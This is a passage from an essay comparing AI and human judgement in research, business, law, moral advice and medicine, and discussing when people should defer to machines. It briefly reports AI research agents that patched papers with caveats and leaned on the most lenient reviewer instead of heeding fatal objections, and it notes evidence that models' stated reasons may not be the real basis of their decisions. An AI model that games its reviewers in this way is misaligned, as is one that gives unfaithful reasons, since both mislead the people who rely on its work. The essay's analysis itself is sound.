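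The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and the one built into their own system never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer. Like Hasselberger and Lott's cook in the burning house, they had been told what was wrong but didn't treat it as a reason to change course.

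Two projects are a very small sample. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. But the AI reviewers found many of the same faults, so human preferences are unlikely to explain all of the criticism. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

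Agents do much better when a computer can score every attempt. For instance, Kirgis and colleagues cite projects in which agents sped up the training of a small language model more than humans had. An agent with a reliable score can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that help. But in open-ended research, somebody has to decide whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the experiment was too small.

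### Running a business

Business tests have a clear score, which is how much money the agent makes or loses. In Vending-Bench, a simulation that Andon Labs published in 2025, models started with $500 and ordered stock and set prices for a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with about $840. In its worst run, though, the model finished with less than the initial $500.

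Later in 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money, partly because it sold goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. Those models are far out of date, and current ones would probably trade better. The simulation still shows that an agent can beat a person on average and yet fail completely in some runs.

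### Average skill and dependability

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, directly reports the difference between average skill and dependability. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success. In 2025 it estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about an hour, but an 80% chance only for tasks of about 15 minutes. Newer models can handle much longer tasks, but the reason for the gap applies to them too.

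Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step of a task. Its chance of completing a task with n steps is

0.99ⁿ

An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing 22. It can take only one step if it must be 99% sure of success. By the same reasoning, an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% only on tasks of less than a minute. METR's ratio of four to one between the task lengths at 50% and 80% success is somewhat larger than the three to one in this example, perhaps because some tasks are much harder for a model than others of the same length.

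How much this matters depends on the job. A programmer can use an agent that fails half the time if it is easy to see which attempts worked, but a hospital can't use such an agent to set drug doses. The calculation also assumes that any mistake ruins the whole task, whereas people complete long projects largely by noticing and correcting mistakes. An agent that could do this well would be far more dependable than its error rate per step suggests. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could notice and correct software faults, which produce error messages, but not a failing research plan.

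### The results by task

The table sorts the findings by the four tasks in the patient's decision. "Lead" includes cases where machines do about as well as experts but cost much less.

| Task | Where machines lead | Where machines trail | What these tests did not measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting results | Diagnosis from written records, and forecasts a few months ahead | Conditional forecasts, and spotting warning signs in simulated video visits | Forecasts over several years |
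| Choosing means | Treatment plans for written cases, and the engineering in a research project | Physical examination, responding to changed symptoms, and dropping a failing plan | Whether patients do better when a machine chooses their treatment alone |
| Weighing values | No result | No result | How much a missed disease should count against the cost of more tests |
| Adopting or revising ends | No result | No clear result | Whether a machine can tell which ends are worth having |

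The bottom two rows are nearly empty because a test can have a checkable result only if somebody fixes the values and ends beforehand. Xi's figure of 3.2 times the cost illustrates this. If the extra tests found one serious illness in every 200 patients, a health service would still have to decide whether the money would do more good elsewhere, and neither the models' accuracy nor the size of the bill would determine the answer.

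Kirgis and colleagues' agents revised their aims when they gave up a bold claim for a safer one. The reviewers could call this a mistake because everyone had agreed from the start that the goal was a publishable paper. They would have no such standard for judging a patient who gives up a long life to attend a wedding.

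## How machines compare where the right answer is disputed

Court decisions, unlike diagnoses, usually have no later result that shows whether they were right. Researchers can still give the same case to judges and AI systems and compare their decisions, but it is harder to tell whether a difference counts for or against the machine.

### Two experiments with federal judges

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked US federal judges to decide an appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. Each judge saw one of four versions of the case. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which made no legal difference, and a weak precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but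 the rates at which judges upheld the lower court differed by 45% between the two defendants.

The law professor Eric Posner and his colleague Shivam Saran later gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of 31 of the judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2025) reports that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, the opposite of the pattern among the judges. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

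Their second experiment used a car accident case that Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given to 61 federal judges. One person was suing another for damages. The accident had happened in one state, both people lived in another, and the court sat in a third. Kansas law capped the damages and Nebraska law did not, so the judge first had to decide which state's law applied. Wyoming courts follow a rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. South Dakota courts follow a standard that the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute applies, which in this case was the state where both people lived.

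| Court sits in | Accident in | Both people live in | Law that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (capped damages) |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (full damages) |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (full damages) |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (capped damages) |

Klerman and Spamann also varied which of the two people was more sympathetic, making eight versions in all. In *Silicon Formalism: Rules, Standards, and Judge AI*, Posner and Saran report that GPT-5 followed the law in 100% of cases, while the judges did so in 52%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors.

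With only two states to choose from, a judge who tossed a coin would have followed the law about half the time, but the judges were probably not choosing at random. In an earlier version of the study, Klerman and Spamann (2021) noted that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. In a later summary, Spamann and Klerman (2023) added that judges who should have applied South Dakota's standard tended to apply the older rule about the place of the accident. A judge who always awarded full damages, or one who always applied the older rule, would be right in two of the table's four rows. We therefore can't tell from the 52% figure whether the judges were careless, generous or attached to a familiar rule.

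The judges had 50 minutes. In court they would have had more time, and clerks to research the point. GPT-5's training data may also have included Klerman and Spamann's article. Even so, current models seem able to handle a technical legal question with a clear answer more reliably than a judge in a hurry.

### Whether the judges made mistakes

Posner and Saran counted every departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann had done. But they warned that some departures might be legitimate, because a standard gives judges some discretion. Similarly, the Washington Post, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, said of the war-crimes appeal that the result shows either how fallible judges are or how wise they are.

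In their first paper, Posner and Saran lean towards crediting the judges with wisdom. Norton (2025), a bankruptcy judge, quotes their view that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from rules that would lead to bad results. She also quotes their main argument that GPT-4o did worse than the judges, because it decided as students do and nobody thinks students are better judges than professionals.

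The comparison with students is weak evidence. Experienced judges are better than students at many things, but they could still be worse at ignoring a defendant's personality. The judges' written reasons in the war-crimes case also count against the charitable reading. Spamann and Klöhn found that the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character, though they could have done so if they thought it should affect the outcome. The appeal also depended on a single issue of law, which left less room for mercy than a sentencing hearing would.

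The discretion defence is also hard to apply to the car accident case. It might excuse departures in South Dakota, where judges had a standard to interpret, but Wyoming's rule left them little to interpret. Judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they still often departed from the rule. Sympathy can't explain the departures either, because Klerman and Spamann found no sign that it affected the judges. The two experiments therefore gave different results on whether sympathy sways judges, and the one that found no effect had about twice as many judges.

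### Law and fairness

A good judge has to know when a rule should give way, but neither experiment was designed to test this directly. Katz and Zamir (2026) tested it in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, using six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash short cases in which law and fairness supported different outcomes, and compared the models' decisions with those of lay people and legal professionals, including judges.

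People balanced the law against fairness, but the models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Suppose a tenant posts the rent a day late because she is in hospital, and the lease lets the landlord evict her for any late payment. A model told to apply the law would allow the eviction, and one told to be fair would let her stay even if the lease were clear, so whoever wrote the instructions would in effect decide the case. Many judges would instead look for an interpretation that respected the lease and kept her in her home.

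Katz and Zamir made the models somewhat less rigid by telling them to consider how sympathetic each side was, or by asking them to predict what a judge would do, but the models remained far more rigid than people. This fits Groff and Symons's prediction that machines would learn the rules but not when to set them aside. All three models are now more than a year old, but GPT-5's perfect score in the car accident case doesn't suggest that newer models are less rigid.

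The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. Parties with similar cases would usually welcome that consistency, but if Chang is right about courts and foster homes, some of the variation between judges is not error.

### What counts as reasonable

Fairness and law are harder to separate when the law requires only what is reasonable. For example, a shop has to clean up a spill within a reasonable time, but no statute specifies how many minutes that is. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions of this kind to 26 language models and 500 people, including how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat and how many weeks someone should have to wait for a criminal trial. About half of the people gave the number they considered reasonable and the rest gave the one they considered ideal, which earlier research had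 found to be different.

The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but varied less. The models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule, and they tended to favour governments and companies. Their answers were closer to those of people who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues told the models to give a number without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering. They also say that others need to confirm these patterns.

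Agreement with ordinary people is a better test of judgements about what is reasonable than of other legal judgements, because what ordinary people expect is part of what "reasonable" means. But people disagree, and an average hides whose opinion the machine's answers match. If tenants think 48 hours' notice is reasonable and landlords think 12, a model whose answer is always 12 is within the range of human opinion but favours the landlords.

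Juries raise a similar problem. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, language models returned guilty verdicts in 21% of cases and people in 49%. The models were more consistent but had biases, such as judging guilt more likely when someone had reported the crime quickly. Someone who thinks it much worse to convict the innocent than to free the guilty may prefer the models' lower rate. But without knowing who was guilty, nobody can tell whether the models judged the cases more accurately or just required more evidence to convict.

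### Persuasion as a test

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposed in 2019 that people should judge AI judges by whether their opinions persuade. In the test that Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots*, describes, a program and perhaps ten average human performers carry out the same tasks, and a panel of experts grades the work without knowing who did it. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average person. It doesn't need to match the best, because courts can't fill every post with outstanding judges either. (For the Supreme Court, the comparison would be with the respected judges who are usually candidates.)

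Volokh's argument for letting such a program decide cases is roughly this:

- If a program can write persuasive briefs, it can write the most persuasive opinion for each possible result.
- It can then choose the result with the most persuasive opinion.
- If an expert panel is persuaded by that opinion, the panel has concluded that the result is correct.
- So a program that writes well enough to be a lawyer could also be a judge, provided that it is secure against hacking and manipulation.

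He would have programs start by drafting opinions for human judges, and would let them decide cases themselves only after judges had found their drafts consistently convincing.

According to Stanford University (2026), 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons of answers to students' questions about contract law, and overwhelmingly preferred those written by AI to those written by other professors. Salinas (2026) reports that they flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers. Lawyers can disagree about such questions, so the result goes beyond tests with an answer key. But the study tested how well AI explains the law to students, which is a different task from deciding which side should lose a case.

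Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that a program could pass Volokh's test perfectly and still be unfit to judge. He imagines a monster that uses only patterns in earlier texts to predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. When it rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, its opinion gives excellent legal reasons, but the real basis for the ruling is that certain words tend to follow others. That doesn't tell Tom why he should pay. The monster could replace an economist, whose forecasts need only be accurate, but a legal decision must also rest on reasons that at least try to justify it.

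This objection applies even if the machine is conscious and makes no mistakes. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds that in many cases there is no right outcome until a court decides. The outcome is then right partly because a defensible process produced it, so people can't evaluate the result alone, as Volokh wants to. A human judge could reconsider every case from the beginning, but then the machine's decision would be redundant.

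But human judges' written opinions may not give the real basis for their decisions either. The war-crimes judges wrote about precedent, which had no detectable effect on their decisions, and left out the defendant's character, which did. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if people can't decide for reasons, the legal system is in trouble with or without machines, and that showing this would not make machines any better. That is true, but he compares actual machines with ideal judges, while a defendant has to choose between the judges and machines that exist.

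He also assumes that any foreseeable AI will decide by correlation. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether a model's reasons affect its decisions. Katz and Zamir found that requiring models to give reasons hardly affected their decisions, although it did affect people's. This suggests that those models, at least, did not base their decisions on the reasons they gave. In University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner also questions whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. He points out that models learn from published opinions, which record how judges justify their decisions but not always how they reach them. A model could therefore follow the official account of judging more closely than any judge has.

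Judges are using these systems anyway. One federal appeals judge asked a chatbot whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and found its answer helpful. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Posner expects judges to rely on AI more and more without always admitting it, which would make it hard to find out whether it improves their decisions.

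### Moral advice

Moral advice has even less of an agreed standard than law, since it has no statutes or appeal courts. Researchers have mostly measured what people think of it. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues had Americans rate GPT-4o's answers to moral dilemmas sent to The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

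The title rightly says "perceived", because raters see a piece of writing but not what happens to anyone who follows it. Suppose a woman asks whether she was wrong to miss her sister's wedding. The columnist tells her bluntly that she was and should apologise, while a chatbot says that her feelings are understandable and lists things to consider. Many readers would call the chatbot more thoughtful, even if following the columnist's advice would have reconciled the sisters. People also tend to give high marks to opinions they already hold, so an adviser with better judgement than the raters might score lower because of it. Using experts as raters, as the law professors' study did, makes it less likely that good writing will hide bad reasoning, but it doesn't help when the experts share a mistake.

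Other experiments have found faults that such ratings could miss. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave models and people the same dilemmas. The models were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing, and most also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. If a nurse asks such a model whether she should report a colleague's mistake, it may answer "no", and it may also answer "no" if she asks whether she should keep quiet about it. Each answer could be well written and get a high rating. Cheung and colleagues traced these biases mainly to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so developers may be able to remove them.

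*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), by Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes tests for whether a model gives good moral answers for good reasons. It distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter. A model might perform well by repeating what people have written about similar cases, so testers can use unusual cases that only look like familiar ones. For example, a man might donate sperm so that his infertile son and the son's wife can have a child. A model could sensibly raise concerns about the strange family relationships that would follow, but if it objected that this was incest, it would be reacting to the case's superficial resemblance to incest.

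Tests like this can expose imitation without settling every moral question, because testers only have to agree that incest is not the issue. The tests are less useful when thoughtful people disagree about which considerations matter. A model that gave no weight to family ties might be missing something important, or it might be correctly ignoring a prejudice.

### Recognising judgement better than the experts'

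Suppose experts and a machine each give yes-or-no answers in 100 disputed cases, and agree in 90. Suppose also that the experts are right in 85, though nobody could know this. In each of the ten disagreements one side is right, so if the machine is right in k of them, the total number of cases it gets right is

75 + 2k

If experts are right in 85 of 100 cases and a machine agrees with them in 90, the machine could be right in anywhere from 75 to 95. The rate of agreement therefore doesn't show whether the machine is better or worse than the experts. A machine that always agreed with them would also be right in 85 cases, so a machine can surpass the experts only by disagreeing with them.

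Some researchers have tried to get round this by comparing machines with the experts' average. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and suggests that the models may therefore be more accurate. That doesn't follow, because the average itself may be wrong. Suppose four judges give sentences of 3, 4, 6 and 7 years for the same crime, and the right sentence is 7. Their average is 5, and their sentences differ from it by 1.5 years on average. A model that gives 4 years passes the test because it is only one year from the average, but it is wrong by three years, while the judges are wrong by two on average. A model that gives the right sentence fails the test because it is two years from the average.

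Agreement after reflection would be a better guide than initial agreement. Researchers could show the machine's argument to judges who disagreed with its answer, give them time to look for flaws, and ask them again a month later. If most changed their minds, that would be some evidence that they had missed something, but the machine might also just be persuasive. To check, researchers could have it argue against its own answer to a second group of judges, who had initially agreed with that answer. If 60% of the first group changed their minds and 55% of the second group did too, the first result would be very weak evidence that the machine's answer was better.

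Even careful reflection can fail if everyone starts from the same mistake. People who have always assumed that animals' suffering is unimportant may reject a good argument that it matters, however long they think. Reflection works best for errors that people can recognise by standards they already hold, such as an overlooked precedent or an inconsistency between two of their decisions.

Testers can check a system's consistency without agreeing on the right answers. If it gives opposite answers to two wordings of the same question, at least one is wrong. Suppose testers word each of 100 dilemmas in two ways, and a model contradicts itself on 30 of them. At least 30 of its 200 answers, or 15%, must be wrong. (In hard choices, either option may be acceptable, but then the model should have said so.) Testers can do the same with human experts, and a machine that contradicted itself much less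 than they did would be better at avoiding one kind of error.

But a system can be consistent and still be wrong, as a judge who always found for the landlord would be. Testers also have to decide which differences between cases should not matter, which is easy when only the wording changes but much harder when the defendant does. The war-crimes experiment was itself a consistency test, and GPT-4o passed while the judges failed, but only on the assumption that a defendant's character is irrelevant. Anyone who thinks character should count would say that the test scored the wrong answer as correct.

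The last possibility is to wait and see whether later generations agree. In 1896 the US Supreme Court allowed Louisiana to segregate railway carriages by race, and only Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. In 1954 the court ruled unanimously against segregated public schools, and few lawyers now doubt that Harlan was right. A machine that accurately predicted the decisions of a typical judge of 1896 would have sided with the majority. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1896 and ask it about the 1896 case and others on which opinion has since changed. If it regularly took the side that later prevailed, imitation of its contemporaries couldn't explain its answers.

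Such a result would be impressive but hard to interpret. Later opinion can be mistaken too, and a model might predict how opinion would change without assessing how it should change. Today's machines may also change the opinions that people later use to assess them. If judges consult a system for twenty years, they will probably come to agree with it whether or not it is right. A court could avoid this by having a system write opinions in a sample of disputed cases and sealing them for twenty years, but the judges deciding those cases would then miss good advice.

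## When a person should defer to a machine

A doctor may know that a program diagnoses better than she does on average and still not know what to do when its diagnosis of a particular patient differs from hers. She could defer to the program, which means adopting its diagnosis because the program gave it and not because of the reasons behind it. Or she could treat its diagnosis as evidence and make up her own mind. Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference favours deferring to a superintelligence, but most of the arguments about deference concern human authorities, such as governments and experts.

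### Raz on authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify people in subjecting their will to somebody else's. The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff had argued that nothing could, because everyone has a duty to always act on their own moral assessment. Raz thought that people who insist on this may act worse than they would if they deferred.

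On Raz's view, people are normally under someone's authority if following that person's directives would help them comply better with reasons they already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls this the normal justification thesis. For example, a junior doctor already has good reason not to overdose her patients. If a hospital pharmacist sets a maximum dose for a drug, and she will overdose fewer patients by keeping to it than by working out every dose herself, the pharmacist normally has authority over her on that question.

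Raz also held that an authority's directive should replace a person's own reasons on the matter, which philosophers call preemption. It follows from the thesis in a few steps:

- The pharmacist has already weighed the reasons for and against a higher dose.
- The doctor does better by keeping to the limit than by weighing those reasons herself.
- If she weighs them again and keeps to the limit only when she agrees with it, she is back to relying on her own judgement and loses the benefit.
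- So the limit should replace her own reasons about the dose, rather than join them as one more consideration.

The pharmacist's limit replaces only the doctor's reasons about the dose. She still has to consider whether the patient wants the drug. Critics object that nobody can tell when a directive is wrong without weighing the reasons again. Raz answered that people should depart from a directive only when it is clearly wrong. If a misprint puts the limit at 500 grams instead of 500 milligrams, the doctor can see the mistake without redoing the pharmacist's work.

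A program that set better dose limits than the pharmacist could also satisfy Raz's thesis. But a specialist who chose doses better without the program would have no reason to follow it, and its skill with doses would give it no authority over how to tell a patient bad news.

Raz added an independence condition, which requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself. Government psychologists might choose better friends for a man than he would, but it would still be better for him to choose his own. The patient deciding about the risky operation could say the same about how to spend their remaining years, but could hardly say it about the dose of anaesthetic. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, points out that people may be unable to compare the value of a better result with the value of deciding for themselves.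 In that case, whether to defer may itself be a hard choice.

A person can also have good reason to follow someone's instructions without having a duty to do so. Stephen Darwall notes that a client may invest better by following a financial adviser, but doesn't owe the adviser obedience. The same is true of most advice from AI systems. In a more extreme example, a man named George opposes the Nazis but agrees to run a weapons factory for them, because he knows he would run it worse than anyone else. He serves his own ends best by doing as they direct, but it would be perverse to say they have rightful authority over him.

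### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Raz wrote mainly about what people should do. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended preemption to what they should believe, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) examines whether it should apply to AI. The main argument for preemption is based on track records. If a program is right more often than a doctor, she risks making its answer worse whenever she mixes in her own opinion.

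Lange gives three reasons for rejecting preemption. An authority may not have considered everything the user knows, and a program's good record may lead users to assume that it has. People who have learned to trust a bad authority find it hard to stop, especially when algorithms also choose what they read. Finally, a doctor who sets aside her own reasons and accepts an unexplained diagnosis gets no other reasons in their place, so she depends on the program without understanding the case.

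The last objection applies best to programs that return only a label. Current chatbots explain their answers at length, but as with AI judges, the stated reasons may not be the real ones. A doctor who reads an explanation may still not learn why the program gave its answer.

Lange prefers a total-evidence view, on which an authority's judgement is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. He would have users defer to a proven system by default, but hold back or reconsider in four situations. For a program that identifies skin cancer, they might look like this:

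- The question lies outside the system's proven field. The patient is a baby, and the makers tested the program only on adults.
- The system shows bias or keeps making the same error. It often misses cancers on dark skin.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees, such as an experienced dermatologist.
- The user knows something that the system probably did not consider. The patient burned herself on that spot last week.

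This is closer to preemption than it sounds, because the user defers whenever none of the four situations arises, much as Raz would have people follow a directive except in clear cases. The fourth situation matters most, because it lets the doctor use observations that the program lacks. But an overconfident doctor can also use it as an excuse to ignore the program whenever she likes, since she can nearly always think of something it may have missed.

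Lange thinks few current systems qualify for deference even by default. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on that accuracy, and some way for users to notice when the system fails. Some medical imaging programs come close.

### What an override costs

Suppose a doctor and a program each judge whether 1,000 patients have a disease, and half of the patients do. The program is right 90% of the time and the doctor 75%, both for patients who have the disease and for those who don't, and their errors are independent.

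| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 675 | 225 |
| Program wrong | 75 | 25 |

The doctor and the program disagree in 300 cases. The program is right in 225 of these, or 75%, and the doctor is right in the other 75. If the doctor always defers, she gets 900 of the 1,000 cases right. If she overrides the program in a third of the disagreements, chosen at random, she replaces 75 right answers with wrong ones and 25 wrong answers with right ones, so her accuracy falls from 90% to 85%.

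She can do better only by choosing which disagreements to override. Let h be the share of the program's 75 mistakes that she overrides, and f the share of its 225 correct answers that she overrides. The number of cases she gets right is then

900 + 75h − 225f

which is more than 900 only if h is more than three times f. So the doctor has to be over three times as likely to override the program when it is wrong as when it is right. The better the program, the harder this becomes. If it were right 98% of the time, she would have to be more than sixteen times as likely.

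A doctor who knows when she is reliable can improve on a program that is more accurate than she is overall, by overriding it only in those cases. Suppose the program is right 90% of the time. She is right 95% of the time in half the cases, perhaps because she has seen many similar patients, and 55% of the time in the rest, so her average is 75%. If she overrides the program only in the first half, she will be right in about 68% of those disagreements, and overall accuracy will rise from 90% to 92.5%. If she feels surer in half the cases but is no more reliable in them, the same policy will lower accuracy to 82.5%.

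The figures also show how preemption differs from the total-evidence view. If the doctor cannot tell when she is more reliable than usual, she should accept the program's answer every time under both views, but her confidence in it should differ. When she and the program agree, they are right 96% of the time, and when they disagree, the program is right 75% of the time. A doctor who ignored her own opinion, as preemption requires, would be 90% confident in both cases.

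Suppose a program says that a patient has no cancer, a doctor thinks the patient does, and the chance of cancer when they disagree this way is 25%. The doctor should believe the program, but a 25% chance of cancer is a good reason to order another test. People can therefore defer to a machine about what is true and still act on the possibility that it is wrong.

### Whether people know when to override

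Karlan and Allen count awareness of one's own limits as part of practical wisdom. The doctor needs this awareness, and she also needs to know the machine's limits. Experiments suggest that people often lack this skill.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together usually improved on people's own results when people were better than the AI, but usually gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

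Those systems are now old, but experiments with language models have found similar losses. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those who used their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors apparently ignored much of its good advice.

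People also follow bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite having enough evidence to see that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 45% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Those who saw some deliberately wrong advice from a language model still scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who saw only correct advice.

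Telling people to trust machines more, or less, would therefore correct one mistake and worsen the other. An alternative is to decide in advance which cases need a person. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which covered over 100,000 women, a program scored each breast X-ray for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the X-rays, and two read those with the highest scores. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every X-ray without AI, and required 44% fewer readings. The trial shows that people with a program can do better than people alone, but it did not test the program alone.

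Putting a person in charge of a machine does not guarantee that anyone will notice its errors. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had an employee in the driver's seat to take over if it made a mistake, but she had mostly been looking at her phone because the car had been driving well. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, list other reasons why supervisors fail to step in, such as not understanding the system or being too slow for it, as anyone would be in high-frequency trading.

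Wood and Rebera still think that human judgement can make opaque systems safer. If a system flags an unarmed man as a threat, a guard who checks the video can see that he has no weapon. Like Dreyfus, they argue that nobody could write this skill down as rules. But neural networks don't need written rules, so a second machine might also be able to check the video. Their suggestion that people treat judgement as a finite resource is more useful. A guard who checks 500 alarms a day will probably check them badly, and might catch more errors by carefully checking 20 that are difficult for the system.

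### Deferring about right and wrong

Most people don't find it odd to believe a weather forecast without understanding meteorology. It seems stranger for someone who knows all about how farms treat animals to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so. Sarah McGrath calls this pure moral deference in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), because the person has all the facts and takes only the moral verdict from somebody else.

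Alison Hills explains what might be wrong with it in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009):

- An action has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
- To do this reliably, people need to understand why it is right, which includes being able to explain it and to judge similar cases.
- People who merely defer may learn what is right without understanding why.
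- So they have good reason not to defer, even to someone who is usually right.

Hills does not object to asking for advice. A nurse could ask a chatbot whether to report a colleague's mistake, consider its arguments and then decide. But Hills opposes reporting the colleague simply because the chatbot said so.

David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that if the nurse knows an adviser is more likely to be right, deciding for herself exposes patients to a greater risk of being wronged so that she can act with more understanding. He thinks protecting the patients matters more. Paulina Sliwa argues in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people often sensibly ask friends for moral advice, for instance when they suspect that self-interest is distorting their view. Someone who defers because she is anxious not to wrong a patient also has a morally good motive, even if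 she can't explain the verdict.

These replies are strong when the nurse has good reason to think that the adviser is more reliable, but with a machine she may have none. McGrath pointed out in later work that people have no independent results against which to check a supposed moral expert, so nobody can say that such an expert is right 90% of the time. Raz's account has the same gap. A machine might help people comply better with moral reasons, but they would need to know this before they could justify deferring to it.

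People can sometimes know enough about a particular kind of mistake they make to justify deferring to a machine that avoids it. An employer who has repeatedly favoured applicants from her old school could defer to a system that never sees where applicants studied, at least about whom to interview. She needs to believe that the system avoids a bias she can't correct in herself, but not that it is wise. People can also defer on the factual part of a moral question. A family deciding whether to turn off their father's ventilator may accept a program's estimate that he is very unlikely to recover, and still decide for themselves whether to let him die.

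### Losing the ability to judge

A person who always defers to a machine may eventually lose the ability to judge well. In *AI and Phronesis* (2022), Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman ask what would be left to worry about if AI systems became fairer than people. Like Vallor, they fear that people will lose the ability to judge if machines take over the decisions that give them practice, such as hiring and sentencing. They add, following Aristotle, that using this ability is part of living well, so even fair and accurate systems could leave people worse off.

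The objection to Vallor's argument, that other people should not have to suffer so that a judge can practise, applies here too. Eisikovits and Feldman take it seriously, but answer that people value more than good outcomes, and that losing practice in some areas may weaken judgement in others. The second point is a psychological prediction that needs evidence, since a manager who stops choosing staff may get worse at it without becoming a worse father.

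There is some evidence that doctors lose particular skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres in Poland that had introduced a program for spotting adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without the program, the doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before it was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

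A fall of six percentage points could mean many missed growths, but the study was observational, so the patients or working conditions may also have changed. The centres carried out far more colonoscopies in the later period, which may have made doctors hurry. Even with the program, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the earlier period. Loss of skill may explain some of the fall, but the program should have made up for at least part of that loss, so something else had probably changed too.

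Lange thinks his total-evidence view would help experts keep their skills, because they would have to stay alert for cases where they should not defer. But if one case in 200 is an exception, a doctor could defer in the other 199 without thinking about them, which would make her less able to spot the exception.

Hospitals could instead plan for doctors to practise diagnosis. If the doctor who is right 75% of the time worked without the program in one case in ten, overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 88.5%, so her practice would cause some wrong diagnoses. She could avoid most of these errors by writing down her own answer before seeing the program's and then usually accepting the program's. She could also learn from the disagreements where she tends to go wrong. But this takes time, and a hospital that bought the program to save time might not allow it.

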